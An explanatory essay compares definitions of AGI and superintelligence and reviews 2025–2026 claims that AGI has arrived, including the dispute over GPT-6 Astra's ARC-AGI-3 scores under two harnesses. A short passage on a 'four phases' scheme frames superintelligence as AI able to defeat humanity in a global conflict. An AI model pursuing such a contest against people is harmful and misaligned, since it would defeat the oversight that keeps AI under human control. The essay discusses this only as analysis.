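In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that excelled at physics but lacked social skills would therefore not qualify. The definition goes beyond the second threshold, being better than every human, but Bostrom didn't specify by how much. He also left open how such an intellect would be built and whether it would be conscious. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the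 first third of the 21st century.

He also explained why companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than a person at many tasks. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. An AI would therefore find it harder to outperform an organisation than an individual at designing an airliner, but much easier at answering a quick question. A claim that an AI is better than organisations needs to specify the task.

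Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* changes the definition slightly, to an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. This version omits the word "best", so it is unclear which humans he meant.

### The higher bar in "From AGI to ASI"

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by requiring artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. At a minimum, they imagine such a group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work. The AI should also be perhaps ten times faster, finishing within about a year.

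The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a cut-off, the standard would rise whenever people got better tools, and the experts could in principle match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer. But with the cut-off, an AI could qualify by beating experts without modern AI, even if a present-day team with good AI tools could do better.

The researchers use "collective" to mean the best that any group from the whole human population could achieve, whether that takes one genius or a large team. This definition deals with Bostrom's example of conversation, because the AI has to beat the best individual at any task where a team would do worse than one person. It also puts their standard between a large organisation and all of humanity.

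They considered another definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans helping. This resembles Cotra's "supremacy". They thought it might be a much higher bar, since people could keep adding something useful long after AI had overtaken them.

Genewein and colleagues were content with rough descriptions because they see intelligence as a continuum. Its formal version is the Legg-Hutter score, which two of the paper's authors devised:

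Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the AI and μ is an environment with a task in it. *V* is the total reward the AI can expect to earn there, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that could produce the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more, so one that needs a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs a 20-bit program.

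A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. The researchers call this "universal AI" and place it above ASI, at the end of the scale. But nobody can build AIXI or calculate the score exactly, so testers can't use the formula to determine where ASI begins. The weights also don't reflect what people value well. Simulating a hospital takes a far longer program than simulating a game of noughts and crosses, so the hospital gets less weight. The score could count only tasks of human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

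### Aguirre's three grades of AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to "human-level" as a threshold because people differ too much from one another and AI's abilities are too uneven. He grades general-purpose AI instead:

- **Weak AGI** performs tasks at the level of an average human and sometimes better. His examples were the leading chatbots of early 2025.
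- **Partial AGI** performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. He thought that OpenAI's o3 model, given the right tools, might qualify in mathematics, programming and some sciences.
- **Full AGI** performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, without supervision. It also learns efficiently and transfers what it learns to new fields.

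Above these is superintelligence, which outperforms humanity's collective expertise. Aguirre compares dealing with it to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

Full AGI is already superhuman. "No human has this type of intelligence," Aguirre writes, because nobody is a top expert in everything. He asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know combined into one tireless worker who speaks 100 languages and earns less than the minimum wage. This is an argument about breadth, since a full AGI might be no better at planning surgery than the best surgeon but, unlike the surgeon, could also run a bank.

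Aguirre makes autonomy part of the definition, as OpenAI's charter does, and suggests that "AGI" could stand for "autonomous general intelligence". Under his definition, a system with expert knowledge of every field would still be only a partial AGI if it needed regular supervision. His wording on skill varies slightly. Full AGI requires *top* experts' performance in the main text, but only "expert level", which many more people reach, in his summary table.

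### Four phases, all called AGI

The "four phases" proposal divides AGI into Below-human, Human-level, Moderately-superhuman and Superintelligent AGI. The name therefore covers everything from chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the lowest phase, to machines that could overpower humanity. Under this proposal, calling a system AGI conveys almost nothing unless the speaker also names the phase.

A system is moderately superhuman when it regularly does things that people say no human they know of could have done. This standard depends on which humans the observer knows of, and chess programs have met it for decades at chess. It is meant for general systems that routinely make discoveries like Einstein's, or achieve what has so far taken whole societies, such as eradicating smallpox.

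The fourth and last phase, superintelligence, begins when AI would defeat humanity in a global struggle. Humanity would beat below-human AI, would probably beat human-level AI, and would have an even chance against moderately superhuman AI, the third phase. An AI's phase therefore depends on people's defences as well as its own abilities. If governments could reliably switch off every data centre, an AI might drop from the fourth phase to the third without losing any skill.

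The same system can therefore have very different names:

| An AI that… | Bostrom (1998) | Genewein and colleagues | Aguirre | Four phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches ordinary people at most cognitive tasks | Not a superintelligence | AGI | Weak AGI | Human-level AGI |
| Matches experts at most cognitive tasks, with some supervision | Not a superintelligence | Between AGI and ASI | Partial AGI | Human-level or moderately superhuman |
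| Slightly beats the best human at every cognitive task, working alone | Not yet, since it must be "much smarter" | Between AGI and ASI | Full AGI | Moderately superhuman |
| Beats tens of thousands of experts working together, at nearly everything | Superintelligence | ASI | Superintelligence | Depends on who would win a conflict |

The sharpest disagreement is over the second row. Aguirre's name for such a system implies that it falls short of AGI proper. Genewein and colleagues think that AI at expert level across a broad set of tasks would already be past AGI, and "arguably" a form of superintelligence, because their baseline is the median human and very few people are experts in even two fields.

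### How human-level skill could become superhuman

An AI with only human-level skill might still outperform an organisation. A company that trains one good AI engineer can make as many copies of it as it has chips to run, each with everything the original learned on the job. In the airliner example, 10,000 copies, each no more skilled than the engineers they replaced but five times as fast, would finish the design in 1.6 years if the work divided perfectly.

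Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. If this continued for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. For each AI running today, developers could then run more copies than there are people. The researchers find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, all working much faster than people, would amount to ASI.

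Shared memory would make the copies more capable than the same number of separate individuals. People teach one another slowly, through speech and writing, while AI copies can exchange complete records of what they have seen and done. Identical models can also pool the changes that training makes to their weights, and Aguirre adds that developers can sometimes merge the skills of separate networks. One copy could learn to fix a fault and pass the skill to the rest. An AI chief executive could also consult every worker directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers.

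Copies and speed help in different ways. Suppose a project takes one expert 100 weeks: 60 weeks of work that a team could share, 30 weeks of steps that each depend on the one before, and 10 weeks of waiting for physical tests.

| Who does the project | Shareable work | Steps in order | Tests | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Ten AI copies at the expert's speed | 6 | 30 | 10 | 46 |
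| One AI at ten times the speed | 6 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
| Ten AI copies at ten times the speed | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 13.6 |

Speed helps more than copies here because it also shortens the steps that must happen in order. Neither can bring the total below ten weeks unless the AI can avoid the tests, for instance with an accurate simulation. Better AI therefore speeds up mathematics more readily than medicine, where researchers have to wait for patients to respond.

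*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, summarises his names for these advantages. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't. Copying a human-level AI doesn't directly produce a quality superintelligence. A million copies of an average mathematician might never find a proof that depends on an idea none of them could have. But Bostrom thought each form could eventually develop the others, since a fast enough research team could design a cleverer AI.

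One participant in the reading group doubted that adding minds achieves much. The participant had used four lists of significant advances in science and technology, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the total number of advances would have stayed roughly the same. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment was much harder than the one before, and doubted that science would progress as fast today with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s.

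The replies are more convincing, because a list of great discoveries has room for only so many per century, however many people do research. But large groups clearly do waste some of their effort, so humanity as a whole may be easier to outperform than its size suggests, and the fourth threshold may be closer to the third than it seems. A large population of AIs might waste effort too. Human teams benefit from having members who think differently, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of one model can get the same benefit.

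A definition therefore has to specify whether it applies to one copy of an AI or to all copies together. Genewein and colleagues allow millions of copies to count as a single ASI. By that rule, a developer with a human-level AI could in principle reach superintelligence by buying more chips to run more copies.

### "Almost all humans" and "all humans"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *The Wall Street Journal* in January 2025 that AI might be better than almost all humans at almost everything by around 2027 or not much later. He expected it to become better than *all* humans at everything, including robotics, later. These forecasts are much further apart than they sound, because "almost all humans" can, read literally, be a lower standard than "most experts". Lawyers make up well under 1% of the world's population, so an AI could know more contract law than 99% of humans and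 still be worse than every practising lawyer.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with millions of copies running at once. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an image Aguirre also uses to help readers picture superintelligence.

In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates, AI researchers and former national security officials, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, organised it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This threshold is close to Bostrom's. It is well below that of Genewein and colleagues because the AI has to outperform individuals rather than organisations.

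Aguirre's proposal goes further than the statement because it would also stop companies from building full AGI. A company whose AI only equalled the best human at every task could argue that the statement didn't apply, because its AI didn't "significantly" outperform the best humans. That argument would be weak if the company ran a million copies of the AI.

### "Super Intelligence" as a government term

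On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump, who preferred the term "superintelligence", told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

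According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. The term therefore doesn't refer to a stage of progress. In American government documents, a spam filter would probably qualify as a Super Intelligence, even if it outperforms people only at sorting email.

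A more specific definition may follow. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which only Congress could enact. Until then the order changes no statute and places no duties on private companies. Trump went further than the order on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considered anyone who still used the old term to be "THE ENEMY".

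The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on the same day as the order, uses the term just as loosely. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the companies volunteer to monitor their most advanced models during training and deployment, check that the safeguards work, employ outside auditors and have a board committee review the findings. These commitments cover models that companies are already building. Amodei signed the accord, but that didn't commit him to the view that any of Anthropic's models is superintelligent.

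The term has also entered diplomacy. On 23 September, according to MeriTalk, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He evidently meant AI in general, rather than the machines Bostrom used the term for, which don't yet exist, because he also spoke of countries that "adopt superintelligence" and of existing legal tools against its harmful uses.

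## Claims that AGI has arrived, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

People who claim that AGI has arrived usually mean that AI has reached a particular stage, unlike Trump, whose "Super Intelligence" covers all AI, but they often don't say which stage. Between April 2025 and September 2026, an economist, a policy writer, four academics and two technology executives all said AGI had arrived, but they meant different things by it.

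Someone who rejects a claim that AGI has arrived may think the system is less capable than the claimant believes, or may use "AGI" for a different stage. If both sides would agree after reading the same complete set of test results, their dispute is about what the system can do; otherwise, it is about which stage to call AGI.

### Tyler Cowen on o3

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote of the model, "I think it is AGI, seriously." In his Marginal Revolution post, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, he dismissed benchmarks and offered no definition of AGI, writing that perhaps he knew it when he saw it. He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

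The result of this test depends on what each person had expected AGI to be. Someone who had imagined a well-read conversation partner might agree with Cowen after an hour with o3, but someone who had imagined a colleague who could run a project for months would not. No list of questions would test for the ability to run such a project.

Cowen soon wrote a follow-up, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), claiming that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He conceded that it got some things wrong and that quite simple questions could trick it, and said he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI.

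Marcus complained in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI, including those of Legg and Goertzel. He also pointed out that Cowen never explained why o3 met the standard when earlier models had not. This second point is the best reply to Cowen, because without an explanation nobody can tell what would have fallen short of the standard.

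Marcus also cited o3's mistakes. Colin Fraser, another sceptic, had found that o3 added whole numbers correctly about 87% of the time, whereas ordinary software is always right. But Cowen had already accepted that o3 made silly mistakes, so he and Marcus mainly disagreed about which stage counts as AGI. Cowen was satisfied that o3 beat people on most of the questions he could think of, while Marcus wanted roughly the ability to do anything cognitive that a human can.

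Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who took a middle position. Mollick didn't know whether o3 was AGI, because the term is hard to define, but thought it could credibly be called "Jagged AGI". He described it as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that they often needed expertise to find out where they could trust it.

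Others took Cowen's claim as a reason to drop the term. In an exchange that Milan published as *AGI considered harmful*, Andrew Conner imagines people in the 19th century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines came to dig and bend metal far better than people, but dishwashers only saved time, and people still do most of the work of making clothes. Conner thinks it would be meaningless to ask when machines overtook humans at mechanical tasks in general. But he accepts that "better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks" means something, although people might not notice the day it became true.

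Cowen also wrote that AGI was "not much of a social event" and that he didn't expect share prices to move much. If he was right, he meant a very different stage from the one that worries most forecasters, who care about AGI because they expect it to change a great deal.

### Dean Ball on Claude Opus 4.5

Around the end of 2025, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Cotra describes his claim in the Planned Obsolescence post that proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. Because Ball named a definition, others could check his claim against its two requirements, autonomy and better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work.

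Cotra replied that Opus 4.5 couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. One example can't refute a claim about *most* work, but she also made the more general argument that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly. She thought this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at tasks they could finish in one go. She doubted that a better harness or prompt would be enough to fix it.

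This is a strong objection because most jobs involve some learning. A new employee at a letting agency soon learns which landlord never answers emails and which boiler keeps failing. An agent that writes better letters than its human colleagues still isn't very autonomous if it has to be told these things every morning.

Both sides used OpenAI's definition, so the dispute was largely factual. A survey of what work employers could hand over to Opus 4.5 might have settled it, if the two sides had first agreed on whether to count jobs, hours or wages. Cotra didn't think the argument was worth much effort. She wrote that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down", and she tries to avoid it.

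### Four academics argue from human intelligence

In 2026 *Nature* published a Comment by four members of the University of California San Diego's faculty, the most careful case so far that AGI is already here. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. As Erika Johnson summarises it for the university, their argument runs as follows:

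1. General intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
2. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no human has either. Nor does it require a humanlike mind or abilities beyond those of people.
3. People judge one another's general intelligence from accumulating evidence, without any single decisive test, and should judge machines in the same way.
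4. The leading language models already provide enough of this evidence.
5. So if individual humans have general intelligence, the models have it too.

The fourth step depends on three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues think the models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair because few people reach it.

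Other researchers at the same university had reported a result for the lowest tier in March 2025. Judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it 73% of the time. It must have been better than the real people at giving the impression that judges were looking for. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 can hold an adequate conversation, but five minutes of small talk is a poor test of depth.

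Chen and his colleagues also respond to the objections that language models make things up and have no body. They reply that people have false memories and biases but still count as intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Like Morris and colleagues, they regard autonomy as separate from intelligence. They also argue that companies judge AI by what is profitable, and so demand perfect reliability, instant learning or great discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person.

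The answer about Hawking convincingly rebuts the view that general intelligence requires working hands. The answer about false memories is weaker. It shows that an intelligent mind can make mistakes, but how often it makes them and whether it can tell when it is guessing also matter. The complaint about instant learning also doesn't answer Cotra, because she was comparing AI agents with ordinary employees, who learn over weeks.

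Another objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail at truly new problems. Bergen concedes that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerge. But even the Comment's critics acknowledge that models have solved some open problems in mathematics, which makes the claim that they must fail hard to defend.

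*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by three of those critics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their short response in *Nature*. They argue that the Comment redefines AGI. In their view, the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and success on well-known tests isn't enough evidence of that. They blame commercial incentives for some of the newer definitions, and object to those that measure AGI by economically useful work.

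Economic standards for AGI are older than the critics' history implies, so they aren't a recent dilution of the term. Gubrud's original 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military work, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005. The critics cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, which describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments but doesn't specify how much of it makes a system an AGI.

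Their point about tests is stronger. A person who wins an olympiad medal can nearly always do many easier things that nobody tested, but the same may not be true of a model. Better experiments could show whether models stay competent in unfamiliar situations. They would not settle whether AGI requires as much as a typical person can do or only enough to count as intelligent at all, because that depends on which stage the term refers to.

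### Todd's check against four definitions

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares the models of early 2026, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with four prominent definitions of AGI and concludes that the models met none of them.

| Definition | Standard, as Todd puts it | Why he thinks the models fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Competent AGI | The 50th percentile of skilled humans at a wide range of non-physical tasks | DeepMind's paper rates them only as Emerging, and they lack many metacognitive skills |
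| Hendrycks and colleagues | Human versatility across ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, and he doubts that GPT-5.4 would reach 100% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | At least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | They are worse than almost all humans at some of these tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Employers wouldn't prefer an AI to a person for almost any job |

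Two of these reasons are weaker than they seem. DeepMind's rating dates from 2023, so it is not evidence about GPT-5.4. Todd also replaces "most" work in OpenAI's definition with "almost any job", which is a much higher standard.

Todd's list of things the models did badly is better evidence. By his account, they were worse than nearly everyone at running projects longer than about two days, such as hiring someone to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, couldn't pilot a drone, and ran into trouble when someone tried to scam them. They also couldn't learn from experience that exceeded the amount of text they could hold at once, which he put at about a week's worth.

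Parts of the list were soon out of date. Todd wrote that the best models couldn't beat the children's game *Pokémon*, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. The weaknesses in learning and in managing long projects are harder to dismiss, and the tiers that Chen and his colleagues use barely test for either.

Suppose a model can win an olympiad medal but can't get a bathroom decorated over three weeks. Chen and his colleagues could say that some brilliant mathematicians couldn't either, and that we don't doubt their general intelligence. Todd would say that nearly every adult could, so the model hasn't reached human level. They agree on what the model can do, so their dispute is mostly about which stage counts as AGI. Chen and his colleagues are asking whether the model has general intelligence, while Todd is asking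 whether it could take over most of what people do.

Todd prefers the higher standard because he thinks an AI that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce than a tool, and could dramatically speed up science and economic growth. He considers the claim that AGI is already here "rhetorically deflationary" because if people hear it and little has changed, they may stop worrying about AGI.

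He also rejects the suggestion that the models are already intelligent enough for AGI and need only better surrounding software. He thinks some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built the right software, nobody has built AGI. One of his readers countered that people's abilities also depend on their tools, since a mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and more again with a computer.

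### Who called GPT-6 Astra AGI

The question of what software to allow became much more important on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the last words of the press briefing, spoken by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, he says, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He suggested that people might decide in a couple of years that AGI had arrived with this model, but left users to judge for themselves.

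Brockman did not commit to a definition of AGI. According to a report quoted by M. G. Siegler, he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

Altman was less direct. He told guests at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, and Axios (2026) quotes him as calling this "a very AGI-like thing". The Australian magazine Information Age reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, but also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close. OpenAI's X account listed benchmark results and didn't mention AGI.

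Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made the most direct claim on 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and that Huang was replying. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 400,000 more. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay urging extreme caution and predicting that companies would slow down voluntarily.

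Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, which doesn't make him wrong but is a good reason to want evidence. Huang offered neither evidence nor a definition of AGI.

Huang had made a similar claim in March, that time based on a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, according to Fortune. He then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. According to TechSpot, he did not think an AI could run Nvidia. Under this definition, an AI that made a briefly popular app could count as AGI even if it couldn't do most office jobs. The dispute in this case was about which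 stage counts as AGI, and few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

The best evidence for Brockman's claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, describes it and the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games come without instructions. A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then plan a series of moves. The test is therefore hard to pass by remembering facts.

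A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken, counting only the people who completed it.

The human baseline can be hard to meet. Suppose ten people try a level. Six give up, and the others finish in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, so the baseline is 35. A system that finishes in 36 actions misses the baseline, even though it beats eight of the ten people.

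ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but news reports compared Astra with an average human score of 48%. These figures are compatible because the first means that every game is solvable by people, while the second is OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score, which is reduced by failures and wasted moves.

Earlier models did poorly at the games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

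### Why Astra had two scores

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward, but it has to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined how the official harness of the time affected GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, including any plans, after every action. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

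OpenAI changed two settings. The model now kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and "compaction" summarised a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that these settings measured the model more fairly because its own products use them.

ARC Prize tested Astra with the Standard harness and a second harness of this kind, which it calls the Provider Adapter. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

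| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

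Astra's score varies by 45 points depending on reasoning effort with the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter it hardly varies, and Astra scores higher with no reasoning effort than it does with maximum effort on the Standard harness. This suggests that much of the difficulty in the Standard version is recovering what the model has already worked out.

Which score is fairer depends on what is being compared. The people who took the test remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter puts Astra in a position more like theirs. But comparing models from different companies requires the same conditions for all of them. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. A person with no short-term memory could do so by keeping good notes, and knowing what to write down is also a useful skill.

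OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 near the top of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and explained in a footnote that it had used its own harness. It added that the two settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". But the results table lists the 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW's launch coverage had made the same mistake.

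The improvement is very large on either harness. OpenAI's settings had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, and that was on the public games, where it scored higher than on the private ones, so the settings alone can't account for Astra's score. Harnesses can still raise scores substantially. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Anyone who thinks that solving ARC-AGI-3 proves AGI would have to accept that Opus 5 inside that harness is AGI too.

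ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, so there was little factual dispute about them. It now plans to report both kinds of result on its leaderboard.

### What the score proves

ARC Prize was very impressed by Astra's results. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

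Yet ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra had shown this for one family of games, in which the same action always has the same effect and every level has a fixed goal. Decorating a bathroom has neither feature, since the plasterer may not turn up and the client may change her mind about the tiles. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard to exclude Astra.

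In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was unusually warm about the model itself. As it played the games, Astra had recorded in its own compact notation where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit world models of this kind, and he found the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He thought the key question was how robust the ability would be. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and wrote that success on the test was not proof of AGI, despite the test's name.

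Three days later, Marcus objected to Huang's post on different grounds. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that announcing AGI without defining it first confuses the debate, and that Astra does not meet the conventional definitions anyway. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

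The first of these objections is stronger because nobody can check a claim that doesn't define its terms. The count of one or two out of ten depends heavily on which criteria are listed. The consultancy Forrester complained that several of the ten seem to describe superintelligence more than AGI. If so, a system could reach human level at most work and still score badly.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such examples would refute a claim that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities, but Brockman hadn't claimed that. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that there is no stable definition of AGI to judge Astra against, and that a high score can't by itself show that a system has entered a new category of intelligence.

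### How Astra did on other tests

Results on broader tests were more mixed. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and about five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's index of coding agents, TNW reports, Astra scored 67, level with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 and three points behind Fable 5.1. Neither result suggests that Astra is far ahead of other models or a different kind of system.

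OpenAI's own figures also make it difficult to argue that Astra already meets the definition of AGI in the company's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, a good deal of which is physical. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1% but still under half. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6%. Test designers choose hard tasks, so these percentages don't measure the share of the economy's work that Astra can do.

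Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had also changed several results after it went online, in some cases improving Astra's or lowering Anthropic's. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%, according to TNW. Two Stanford researchers called the practice of rerunning tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who works at the AI company Snorkel, replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should state what they have changed. These changes are a reason to prefer ARC Prize's figures to OpenAI's, but they are too small to affect whether Astra is AGI on any definition.

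Most of the argument over Astra was about which stage counts as AGI, and would have continued even with complete results on what Astra could do. Brockman and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the same scores. But Marcus's question about how well Astra copes outside puzzle games is factual, and the answer would matter under nearly every definition of AGI except a purely "spiritual" one.

### A claim with written criteria

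Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* checks Astra against criteria the consultancy published in August 2025, a step Huang had not taken. Forrester defines AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It divides AGI into four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. It had expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030, and now judges that Astra has reached it.

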